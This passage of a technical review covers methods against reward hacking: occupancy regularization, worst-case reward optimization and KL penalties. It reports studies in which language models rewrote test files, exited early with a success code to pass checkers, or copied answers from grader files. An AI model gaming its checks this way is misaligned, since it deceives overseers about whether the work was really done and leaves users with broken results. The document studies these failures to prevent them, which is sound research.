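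If the reference policy instead enters the sprinkler only 0.01 percent of the time and spends the difference among dry plants, the mean squared error falls to 0.01 and r is at least 0.997. This proxy would look nearly perfect on any ordinary test set drawn from the reference policy. An agent that maximizes it without a penalty still goes to the sprinkler, because the proxy reward is highest there even though the true reward is zero.

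Low average error therefore protects the true return only while the agent's occupancy measure stays close to the one that produced the data. The occupancy penalty accounts for this. Making the sprinkler a hundred times rarer lowers λ from 0.95 to 0.10, because the proxy correlates better with the true reward. But the exploit's √χ² rises from 9 to 90, so its penalty hardly changes, from 8.5 to 9.0.

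### Training with a discriminator

Action-level divergence is easy to compute, because both policies report the probability of each action. No such formula exists for occupancy, which depends on everything the environment does in response. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. For each pair the network outputs a number d, and training minimizes

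agent's average of ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + reference policy's average of ln(1 + eᵈ)

The first term is small when d is high on the agent's pairs, and the second is small when d is low on the reference policy's pairs. For a pair that makes up a share μ of the agent's visits and μ₀ of the reference policy's, the sum of the two terms is smallest when d = ln(μ/μ₀). A well-trained discriminator therefore gives the ratio used in the penalty, μ/μ₀, as eᵈ.

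The algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats five steps:

1. Run the agent and the reference policy in the environment, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging eᵈ − 1 over the agent's pairs.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × (eᵈ − 1) from the proxy reward of each of the agent's pairs.
5. Update the agent with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

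The adjustment in step 4 comes from differentiating the penalty. The derivative of χ² with respect to μ(s, a) is 2μ/μ₀, so the derivative of √χ² is (μ/μ₀)/√χ². Subtracting 1 from the ratio shifts every reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. To penalize the KL divergence between occupancy measures instead, the software subtracts λd.

Suppose the garden agent has adopted the exploit and spends 90 percent of its time in the sprinkler. The ratio there is 90, so step 4 subtracts 9.4 from the proxy reward of 10 and leaves 0.6. Among watered plants, which the agent now visits less than the reference policy does, the adjusted reward is 8.1. PPO therefore moves the agent back to the plants.

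The penalty is just as strong early on. An agent that spends 2 percent of its time in the sprinkler, and otherwise divides its time as the reference policy does, has a ratio of only 2 there. But √χ² is also small, at 0.10, and dividing by it as before gives a penalty of 9.4.

This division also makes the method sensitive to errors when the two policies are close, because χ² is then close to zero. The exponential turns a modest error in d into a large error in the ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore clip the penalty term to a fixed range and ignore the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without clipping, numerical errors stopped training. But clipping weakens the guarantee, because an exploit with a large enough proxy reward can outweigh a penalty that has reached its limit.

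The discriminator is the other weak point. Laidlaw and colleagues compared its output with the exact log-ratio in the glucose environment and found a good match. But *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that, with the original code in the traffic environment, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training. A network that can't distinguish the policies and outputs zero for every pair has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Such a network estimates every ratio as 1, so the penalty disappears.

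When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for 200 passes over the data in each round, its loss in the traffic environment fell from 1.4 to below 0.2, but longer training helped little in the glucose and pandemic environments. They also proved that the part of the ratio's error that comes from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it can take sixteen times as much data. Rare states are the hardest case because a batch of 40,000 pairs will usually contain none from a state that the reference policy visits once in a million steps, which leaves the discriminator with no evidence that the policy visits it.

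### Optimizing against the worst consistent reward

ORPO maximizes a lower bound that may be looser than necessary. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward function that has a fixed mean and standard deviation and has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They score each policy using the reward function in this set that gives it the lowest value, and train the agent to maximize that score.

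They find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but one can reach the same answer by separating out what the proxy explains. Any centered and scaled reward in the set has the form

T = rS + √(1 − r²) × U

where U averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with S under the reference policy. The same split works for the agent's behavior. With g for the proxy gain,

μ/μ₀ − 1 = gS + W

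where W is also uncorrelated with S. The average square of the left-hand side is χ², and S has an average square of 1, so W has an average square of χ² − g². The true gain is the average product of the two expressions. The cross terms vanish, leaving

true gain = rg + √(1 − r²) × E₀[ U × W ]

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the last average can't be lower than −√(χ² − g²), and it reaches that value when U is exactly opposed to W. The worst reward in the set therefore gives

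worst true gain = rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Such a reward is low wherever the agent spends more time than its pursuit of the proxy can explain. The reward can be arbitrarily low in states that the reference policy never visits. The assumed average and standard deviation only shift and rescale the true return, so they don't affect which policy is best.

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, this bound is 0.8 at a χ² of 1, where the earlier theorem gave 0.5. At a χ² of 4 it is −0.24 instead of −0.25. The new bound is never the lower of the two. Multiplying both by r and rearranging reduces that statement to

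√(1 − r²) × g + r × √(χ² − g²) ≤ √χ²

which is another case of Cauchy–Schwarz. The two sides are equal only when g = √(1 − r²) × √χ², and at that point both bounds are zero.

Both methods therefore guarantee improvement for exactly the same policies. The max-min bound is also the best possible for a designer who knows only the proxy and r, because some reward in the set attains it. When the bound is negative, the agent does worse than the reference policy under at least one reward with the right correlation.

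The garden has so few conditions that only two rewards fit the constraints. One is the true reward. The other is about 7.5 among watered plants, 4.2 among dry plants and 19.2 in the sprinkler. Under the second reward, the sprinkler is the ingenious device that Leike and colleagues asked about, and it is worth even more than it seems. The max-min method scores each policy by whichever reward is less favorable to it. The exploit then loses 5.76 points relative to the reference policy, which is its loss under the true reward, and the diligent policy gains 1.00.

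The same policies count as improvements under both objectives, but the two objectives can rank those policies differently. Suppose that r = 0.8, one policy has a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, and another has a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 3.24. The ORPO bound is slightly higher for the second policy (0.53 against 0.50). The max-min bound is higher for the first (0.80 against 0.60), because the first policy changes its behavior only in ways that the proxy explains.

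In training, Liu and colleagues keep the discriminator and PPO and adjust the reward to match the new objective. They also need to estimate g². Squaring the average from a single batch gives an estimate that is biased upward, so they multiply the averages from two independent batches instead.

A method that guards against every consistent reward may guard against absurd ones. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version for designers who can list the features that the true reward depends on, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars. This version considers only weighted sums of those features, with no negative weights. The worst reward is then a short list of weights, which designers can read to see which parts of the proxy the agent could exploit. The reference policy's behavior must vary enough to distinguish the features from one another. If the list omits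 something the designers care about, the worst case does not account for it.

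## How occupancy regularization performs in tests

The occupancy theorem can rule out a loss of true reward but doesn't guarantee a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measured how much an agent improves in practice, using the tomato garden and four more realistic environments.

### Five environments and six penalties

Two of the four test environments are the traffic and glucose simulators from the earlier examples. The third simulates the COVID-19 pandemic, and the agent sets the level of lockdown restrictions after seeing test results. The fourth is a small RLHF set-up in which the agent is Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

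| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed of all cars | Short average commute | Imitation of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | All costs except the political cost | All costs | Imitation of real and hand-written government strategies |
| Glucose | Low spending on insulin | Low health risk for the patient | Imitation of a standard insulin controller |
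| RLHF | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | The language model before reinforcement learning |
| Tomato garden | Plants that look watered | Plants that are watered | Policy trained on the true reward, plus 10% random moves |

Laidlaw and colleagues compared six penalties, which applied either KL or χ² divergence to the actions in each state, the states visited, or the state-action pairs visited. For each penalty, they tried a range of coefficients, trained five agents with different random seeds at each one, and recorded the median true return. In the RLHF environment they tested only the action-level penalties, because the occupancy penalties are equivalent to them there.

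The researchers also tuned the other training settings so that an agent without a penalty would exploit the proxy reward. The experiments therefore measure how well the penalties work when reward hacking would otherwise occur, but they don't measure how common it is.

### How much of the available gain survives

For each kind of penalty, the table gives the true return achieved with the best penalty at its best coefficient. The last column gives the occupancy agent's improvement over the reference policy as a fraction of the improvement achieved by an agent trained on the true reward.

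| Environment | No penalty | Reference | Best action-level | Best occupancy | Trained on true reward | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomato garden | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |
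| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | same as action-level | not run | – |

In the glucose test, the occupancy-regularized agent gained 25.0 of a possible 29.2 points. In the pandemic simulator, it gained only 2.0 of a possible 9.6. Part of that shortfall comes from the penalty and part from the proxy, which may not reward the missing improvement at all.

The figure above 100 percent for the tomato garden means that training on the true reward did not find the best policy. The occupancy penalty may have helped the agent learn, since it pushes an untrained agent toward the states that a competent policy visits often.

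Action-level penalties did almost nothing in the pandemic simulator and left the glucose agent slightly worse than the reference policy, but in traffic they recovered 73 percent of the gain. They probably worked better in traffic because a car that stops for good on an on-ramp acts unlike a human driver at every moment, while a slightly low dose of insulin looks normal each time.

Penalizing only the states visited worked poorly in traffic. With χ² it gave −2.18, barely better than the reference policy. The guarantee for this version may not apply here, because it requires rewards that don't depend on the agent's actions. Liu and colleagues, who used the same simulator, list acceleration, which the agent controls, among the terms of its true reward. With KL, the state-only median was better, at −1.34, but the standard deviation across seeds was 22.6, so at least one of the five agents must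 have failed badly.

### The language-model result

The RLHF experiment compares only χ² with KL, so it gives no evidence about occupancy regularization for language-model agents that act over many steps. The best χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81. The χ² penalty was also easier to tune. It improved on the reference policy at five of nine coefficients, which spanned a hundredfold range, while KL did so at two.

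To check the reward model's scores, Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the trained policies' answers with the reference policy's. The median win rate was 52.8 percent with χ² and 51.5 percent with KL. The worst of the five KL runs won only 11.9 percent of the comparisons, while the worst χ² run won 52.0 percent.

However, the KL penalty in this test differed from the usual one. Laidlaw and colleagues added the estimate ρ − 1 − ln ρ to the loss, where ρ is the reference policy's probability of the answer divided by the agent's. For answers sampled from the current model, this estimate's average gradient is that of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence with its arguments swapped. The swapped version penalizes the agent far less for favoring answers that are rare under the reference policy. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to 50 percent gives a penalty of 6.2 nats under the usual KL but only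 0.7 under the swapped one. The gradient of their χ² loss combines the χ² gradient, at half strength, with that of the same swapped KL. Some of the advantage of χ² may therefore come from the weakness of the KL penalty it was compared with.

### Choosing the coefficient without the true reward

Every score in the main table comes from the coefficient with the highest true return. Liu and colleagues object that designers can't choose a coefficient this way because they don't know the true reward during training.

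The choice of coefficient matters because performance can drop sharply between neighboring values. In the pandemic simulator, halving the coefficient of the state-only KL penalty from 0.012 to 0.006 lowered the median from −10.60 to −58.08, about twice as bad as with no penalty. In traffic, the best coefficient for the χ² penalty on state-action pairs gave a median of −1.15. At half that coefficient, the median was still −1.35, but the standard deviation was 30.3. At a quarter of it, the median fell to −54.35.

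The theorem offers a cautious default, because its λ never exceeds σ, the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Designers can measure σ without knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues included this value in their sweeps. With the χ² penalty on state-action pairs, it gave these results:

| Environment | Reference | λ = σ | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.85 | −1.15 |
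| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −113.3 | −47.5 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 7.99 | 9.17 |

The default clearly improved results in two environments and made almost no difference in the pandemic simulator. But a stronger penalty is not always safer in practice. In the glucose environment, the agent's true return fell below the reference policy's. This should be impossible in theory for an agent that maximizes the bound, because the reference policy scores zero on it. Either training failed to maximize the objective, or the discriminator gave the wrong penalty. Clipping is an unlikely cause, because the limit on the penalty term was 10¹⁰ in this environment.

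Other settings mattered less. Making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller changed the scores only slightly. Training the discriminator after the policy instead of before it lowered the pandemic score from −10.68 to −11.51 and made little difference elsewhere.

### What a better-trained discriminator changes

Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original traffic code learned almost nothing. They ran ORPO, Laidlaw's algorithm, with the original code and again with longer discriminator training. They also tested their own max-min method, which trains against the worst consistent reward. The table shows true returns. Liu's scores for the reference policies differ from Laidlaw's, especially in traffic, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

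| Environment | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, longer discriminator training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato garden | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | not needed | 16.32 |

With the original code, the traffic agent spent 0.038 percent of its time in state-action pairs that the reference policy apparently never visits. Longer discriminator training cut this to 0.018 percent, and the max-min agent spent no time there. In the tomato garden, where Liu and colleagues could count visits directly, the corresponding shares were 0.025, 0.003 and 0.001 percent. They detected no such pairs in the pandemic and glucose environments but warn that the discriminator may have missed them.

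A more accurate discriminator raised the true return in the pandemic simulator and slightly in the glucose environment, but lowered it in the traffic and tomato garden environments. Liu and colleagues do not explain why. One possibility is that a more accurate penalty also blocks useful behavior that the reference policy rarely shows.

The original ORPO agent did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic simulator, where Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement. This result is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. The agent's proxy return was −10.61 and its true return was −12.84. The difference of 2.23 is the political cost that the proxy omits.

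The reference policy's proxy and true returns were both −12.01, so it incurs almost no political cost, and the proxy agrees almost perfectly with the true reward on its behavior. Because the correlation is near 1, the theorem's formula sets λ near zero. The guarantee then depends almost entirely on the agent never leaving the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, which a discriminator trained on a limited sample can't enforce.

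### Returns in the worst case

Liu and colleagues also scored each policy under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation r, expressing the scores in standard deviations relative to the reference policy. These scores exclude the pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the worst reward has no lower limit.

| Environment | r | ORPO | ORPO, longer discriminator training | Max-min |
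|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato garden | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | −1.84 | not needed | −0.10 |

The max-min agents scored best in four of the five environments, but the score is the quantity they were trained to maximize, at the same r. In the tomato garden, ORPO with longer discriminator training scored higher. Liu and colleagues still consider the max-min agent more robust there because it spends less time in unseen pairs. By their figures, this makes up for its lower score only if the reward for an unseen pair can fall below about −13,500 standard deviations, which is implausible in a garden where the robot earns points for watered plants.

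Every score in the table is negative, so at these values of r neither the ORPO bound nor the max-min bound guarantees that any of the trained agents beats its reference policy. Most of them did beat it under the true reward, because the true rewards were much more favorable than the worst case.

The sizes of these scores also look unreliable. For one max-min traffic policy, Liu and colleagues report −2,795 at r = 0.1 and −268 at r = 0.3. In the max-min formula, the factor √(1 − r²) falls only from 0.995 to 0.954 between those values, so the two scores should differ by about 5 percent. At most, the table supports a ranking of the methods.

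The second version of the max-min method considers only rewards built from known features. Agents trained with it had positive worst-case returns over those rewards, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. The worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues built the worst reward from the true reward's features, one of which was missing during training. Even so, the second version had the highest true return in the pandemic simulator, −9.90.

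In one case, the worst-case weights revealed a real flaw in the proxy. For the original ORPO agent in the pandemic simulator, the largest of the four weights, 0.95, was on political cost, which was missing from the proxy. The method could find this only because Liu and colleagues had listed political cost as a feature. A designer who thought of it would probably have included it in the proxy from the start.

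A less extreme test used 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each level of correlation. The max-min agents had the highest average return and the least variation over a wide range of correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulators. In the RLHF environment, an ensemble of five reward models had a true return of 16.12, below both ORPO and max-min.

### When no penalty strength works

Opryshko and colleagues used four gridworlds, with ten random seeds each, to test whether a suitable λ exists. For each seed, they trained a safe policy in a version of the gridworld without the exploit, a hacking policy on the proxy reward, and a desired policy on the true reward. They used the safe policy as the reference and checked whether any λ ranked the desired policy above the other two on the penalized objective.

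Let G be a policy's gain in proxy return over the safe policy, and D its divergence from it. The desired policy beats the safe one only if λ is below G(desired)/D(desired). If the hacking policy has the larger proxy gain, it must also have the larger divergence, and the desired policy beats it only if λ is above

( G(hacking) − G(desired) ) / ( D(hacking) − D(desired) )

Some λ meets both conditions exactly when

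G(desired) / D(desired) > G(hacking) / D(hacking)

The desired policy must therefore gain more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the exploit. Suppose the desired policy gains 4 points at a divergence of 2, and the exploit gains 10 points at a divergence of 4. Then no λ works, because it would have to be both below 2 and above 3. If the exploit's divergence were 8, any λ between 1 and 2 would work. In the simplified garden described earlier, the diligent policy gains 1.9 points per unit of √χ² and the exploit only 0.35, so every λ between about 0.22 and 1.9 works.

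Results in the gridworlds were less favorable. In Box Moving, the robot should push a box upward, but one cell gives a bonus that the robot can collect repeatedly by moving the box down. In Absent Supervisor, the robot can take a forbidden shortcut that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Tomato Watering is the original garden with the bucket. In Rocks and Diamonds, the robot should collect diamonds, which earn 1, and avoid rocks, which earn −1, but a switch changes the reward for a rock to 10.

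Opryshko and colleagues made the policies random in two ways. The "soft" policies choose actions with higher estimated values more often, and the "greedy" policies take the best action except for occasional random moves. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which a workable λ exists.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
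| Soft | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The failures arise because a good new strategy can be as far from the safe policy as an exploit that earns more proxy reward. In Rocks and Diamonds, a rock earns ten times as much as a diamond once the robot has used the switch, so the penalty would cancel the exploit's advantage only if the exploit were much farther from the safe policy than the good strategy is. Occupancy regularization may recover a low share of the gain in the pandemic simulator for a similar reason, if the best strategies differ greatly from anything governments tried.

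Allowing a different λ for each seed made it easier for occupancy regularization to succeed in this test. But the test only ranked three fixed policies, which put the method at a disadvantage, because an agent trained with the penalty could settle on a policy between them that improves on the safe one without using the exploit. The results also depend heavily on how the policies are randomized. In Absent Supervisor, the success rate was 100 percent with soft policies but only 40 to 50 percent with greedy ones.

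The choice of reference policy probably explains much of why Opryshko's results differ from those in Laidlaw's tomato garden, where ORPO did better than training on the true reward. Laidlaw's reference policy was close to a good policy, differing mainly by its random moves. Opryshko's safe policy was trained in a different version of the garden and could be much farther from the desired policy.

In all four gridworlds, Opryshko's own method, which screens new experiences instead of penalizing divergence, performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, however, it avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model of the garden that tracked which plants were really watered.

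## When the reference policy already exploits the proxy

Most reference policies in these tests rarely exploited the proxy. If the reference policy exploits it often, every defence based on closeness is weaker, because the agent can exploit the proxy while staying close to the reference policy. Language models are especially vulnerable to this problem, since their reference policy is usually a model fine-tuned on more examples than anyone could check by hand.

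### How a KL penalty amplifies an exploit

Suppose an exploit earns A points more proxy reward than the other responses, which all earn the same. By the earlier formula for relative odds, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the exploit's reference odds by exp(A/β). With A = 5 and β = 1, the factor is about 148. If the reference policy exploits 1 percent of the time, its odds of exploiting are 1 to 99. The ideal policy's odds are then about 1.5 to 1, so it exploits about 60 percent of the time.

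| Exploit rate of the reference | Agent at β = 2 | Agent at β = 1 | Lowest β that keeps the agent at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 94% | none |
| 1% | 11% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.5% | 0.80 |
| 0.001% | 0.012% | 0.15% | 0.58 |

In the first row, strengthening the penalty by raising β lowers the agent's exploit rate toward the reference policy's 10 percent, but never below it. In the other rows, the reference policy exploits the proxy less often, so designers can use a weaker penalty, which leaves more room for useful changes.

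Other measures of closeness have the same weakness. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10 percent of the reference policy's behavior can raise an exploit rate of 1 percent to 10 percent, and one that samples from the top 1 percent raises it to 100 percent. Under a KL budget of 2.1 nats, the exploit rate can reach 60 percent when the reference rate is 1 percent, and 23 percent even when the reference rate is 0.001 percent.

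### Exploit states under occupancy regularization

Occupancy regularization penalizes an exploit less if the reference policy already visits the exploit states. In the simplified garden, the exploit had a √χ² of about 9 when the reference policy spent 1 percent of its time in the sprinkler. If the reference policy instead spends 10 percent of its time there, with the extra time taken from the dry plants, the exploit's √χ² falls to 2.7.

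The extra visits also lower the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward from 0.88 to 0.22, because the two disagree at the sprinkler. The theorem's formula then raises the penalty coefficient λ from 0.95 to 2.00. The table shows the policy that maximizes the penalized objective in each case. The last row keeps λ at 0.95, as designers might if they had estimated r from behavior that exploited the proxy less.

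| Reference's time in sprinkler | λ | Agent's time in sprinkler | True return of reference | True return of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 3% | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 20% | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 30% | 6.0 | 5.6 |

With the correct λ, the agent still improves on the reference policy, but by much less than before, and it doubles the time spent in the sprinkler. With the old λ, it does worse than the reference policy. If the reference policy spends more than about 15 percent of its time in the sprinkler, r becomes negative and the guarantee no longer applies. Designers using occupancy regularization would see this drop in r if they had experts score the reference policy's behavior.

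### A limit on distance but not direction

Moya and colleagues worked out what a KL penalty guarantees when a checker accepts some wrong answers. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − a)/β, where a is the share of the reference policy's answers that the checker accepts. By Pinsker's inequality, this bound also limits how much the exploit rate can change.

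With a = 0.5 and β = 100, the KL is at most 0.005 nats and the exploit rate can change by at most 5 percentage points. If the reference policy exploits 1 percent of the time, the agent exploits at most 6 percent of the time. If the reference rate is 30 percent, the bound only guarantees that the agent's rate is between 25 and 35 percent. The penalty therefore ensures few exploits only when both the reference rate and the KL are small. At β = 1, the bound allows a change of 50 percentage points, which is almost no protection.

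Keeping an agent close to the reference policy can also undo progress. Moya and colleagues give an example with a related penalty, which discourages changes in the relative probability of two accepted answers, one correct and one wrong. If the agent has come to favor the correct answer more than the reference policy does, the penalty pushes it back toward the wrong one.

### Keeping the reference's mix of right and wrong

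Automatic checkers often give the same reward to a correct answer and to a wrong answer they mistakenly accept. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then produces both more often, in the same ratio as the reference policy. Suppose the checker rejects 90 percent of the reference policy's answers and accepts the other 10 percent, made up of 8 percent that are correct and 2 percent that are wrong. With a weak penalty, the agent gives almost only accepted answers, about 80 percent of them correct and 20 percent wrong. Accepted wrong answers are then about ten times as common as before, although their share of accepted answers is unchanged.

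*Wrong the Same Way* tested this in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A model with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 multiplication problems, choosing among 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong string. These accepted errors made up 3 percent of the starting model's training data. The model was right 44 percent of the time, and on average across problems, 12.8 percent of its accepted answers were wrong.

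When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, reinforcement learning without a penalty cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong to about 2.5 percent, and accuracy reached 0.978. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the share returned to its starting value of about 13 percent and accuracy fell to 0.821. Errors inherited from the reference policy explain about two-thirds of the drop, since at that share accuracy could not exceed 0.87 even if the checker accepted every answer. The rest comes from rejected answers, which the agent still gave sometimes because this β multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by only 28.

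The reference policy's mix may be better or worse than what training would reach, depending on how many problems share the same accepted error. Because all problems share the model's parameters, training on a problem where the checker accepts a given wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one where the checker rejects it makes it less likely. The answer tends to become more common overall when the share of its probability that falls on problems where the checker accepts it exceeds the checker's overall acceptance rate. For example, if the checker accepts 60 percent of all answers, a wrong answer tends to become more common if 90 percent of its probability falls on problems where it is accepted, and less common if only 30 percent does. This rule is approximate and leaves out other effects of shared parameters.

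When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong string, training with GRPO and no penalty raised the share of errors among accepted answers by 66 percentage points. Plain gradient descent raised it to 100 percent. Keeping the reference policy's share of 13 percent would have been far better. The increase also depended on step size. With the Adam optimizer, the share rose by about 3 points at one learning rate and 60 points at a rate three times as large.

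A KL penalty toward a mostly honest model should therefore help most against exploits that work on nearly every task, such as rewriting the test file. The penalty can do harm when the errors that the proxy accepts differ from task to task and training without the penalty would have removed them. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests that this difference may explain why some studies of larger models find amplification and others don't, but did not test the idea on those models.

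### Exploits in the training data

Exploits can enter the reference policy through the examples used to fine-tune it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. It can pass by solving the problem, changing the numbers or rewriting the test.

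They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. They fine-tuned open models on this data and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Only two of eight models had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, but with it Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from almost never cheating to cheating 96 percent of the time, always by rewriting the test.

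Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly ever cheated after the same fine-tuning, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. To test whether smaller models needed a larger share of cheating examples, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent on all three datasets, though more slowly with 5 percent. Qwen2.5-3B reached 19 percent with the lowest share and roughly 50 percent with the higher ones. The share needed to induce cheating therefore varies by model, and 1.2 percent was enough for some.

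Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their training settings, so their results show how reinforcement learning amplifies exploitation already present in the starting policy, but not how well a KL penalty would limit it. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on the same game. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, 10 percent of which cheated, then trained it with a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model. The cheating rate was above 96 percent with the penalty coefficient β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01.

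They attribute the failure to the KL penalty acting on individual tokens, whereas cheating is a property of the whole answer. The odds formula suggests a simpler reason. Passing the test earns 1 point, so even with β = 0.01, the odds of cheating over failing can grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Keeping that factor below 10 would require β to be at least 0.43. A penalty that strong would also suppress correct solutions, which earn the same point.

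Damani and colleagues' own method reduced cheating to 1 percent and roughly tripled true accuracy, from 20 to 60 percent. It trains a discriminator to distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations, then multiplies the test reward by the estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. If 90 percent of the model's passing answers cheat but only 10 percent of the demonstrations do, then with an ideal discriminator a cheating answer earns a reward of 0.1 and an honest one earns 0.9. Honest answers lose this advantage once the model cheats only as often as the demonstrations do. In principle, the method therefore also carries over the demonstrations' faults, although the model's measured cheating rate ended up lower than theirs.

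The training data need not contain any demonstrations of cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on synthetic documents about the software that runs and tests code, then applied clean instruction tuning, and finally used reinforcement learning against a checker with known weaknesses. For instance, a program could pass by exiting early with a success code. All four models learned to pass the checker by such tricks, despite the clean instruction tuning and even though the prompt never mentioned the tricks.

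### Cleaning or replacing the reference policy

Filtering the fine-tuning data has the most direct experimental support. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout. The model solved about 78 percent of the problems, more than under any other remedy they tried. The usual filter keeps any example that passes the test, so it had let the cheating examples through. Removing them requires the true reward, but only once, on a fixed set of examples.

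Instructing the fine-tuned model not to cheat worked less well. It brought cheating below 20 percent, but the share of problems the model solved settled near 40 percent with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one. Lowering the reward whenever the model tampered with a file also suppressed cheating and let true performance keep improving. This penalty requires a way to detect tampering during training, which is easy in this game but not in general.

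Filtering can't remove exploits that a model knows from elsewhere. Two of Khalifa's eight models learned to cheat without any fine-tuning on the game, and Hu's models had learned what they needed from documents. Designers may therefore want to start with a reference policy that exploits less often.

Models that could serve as the reference policy differ widely in how often they exploit a proxy. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with software tools, where they could take shortcuts such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 percent.

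If those were the reference rates in the earlier example, with an advantage of 5 points and β = 2, the agent would exploit 66 percent of the time with R1-Zero as the reference and 7 percent with V3. This is only an illustration. Thaman compared finished models and did not train them further, so the benchmark doesn't show that a more cautious reference policy stays cautious under optimization. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks also exploited more often on harder versions, so a model that looks safe on the standard tasks may not be a safe reference for harder ones.

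The choice of reference policy can also lose its effect during training, because some methods periodically replace the reference with the current agent. Any exploit the agent has learned by then becomes part of the new reference.

### Measuring exploits before training

Designers can estimate the reference policy's exploit rate by sampling its answers and checking them more carefully than the training reward does. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how informative this estimate is on short programming tasks with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the starting model. Each task's leakiness score was the share of its passing solutions that failed a larger set of about 100 tests.

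This score predicted where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the check had flagged, 46 percent of rewarded solutions failed the larger test set, compared with 2 percent on the other tasks. The overall share of rewarded solutions that failed did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang trained without a KL penalty, so training can preserve the starting model's errors even without one. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the errors looked like honest mistakes specific to each task rather than a trick that worked on every task.

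The stricter check, a larger test set, also needs to be validated. In the main experiment, only about 48 percent of the rewarded solutions that failed it were clearly wrong programs. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests.

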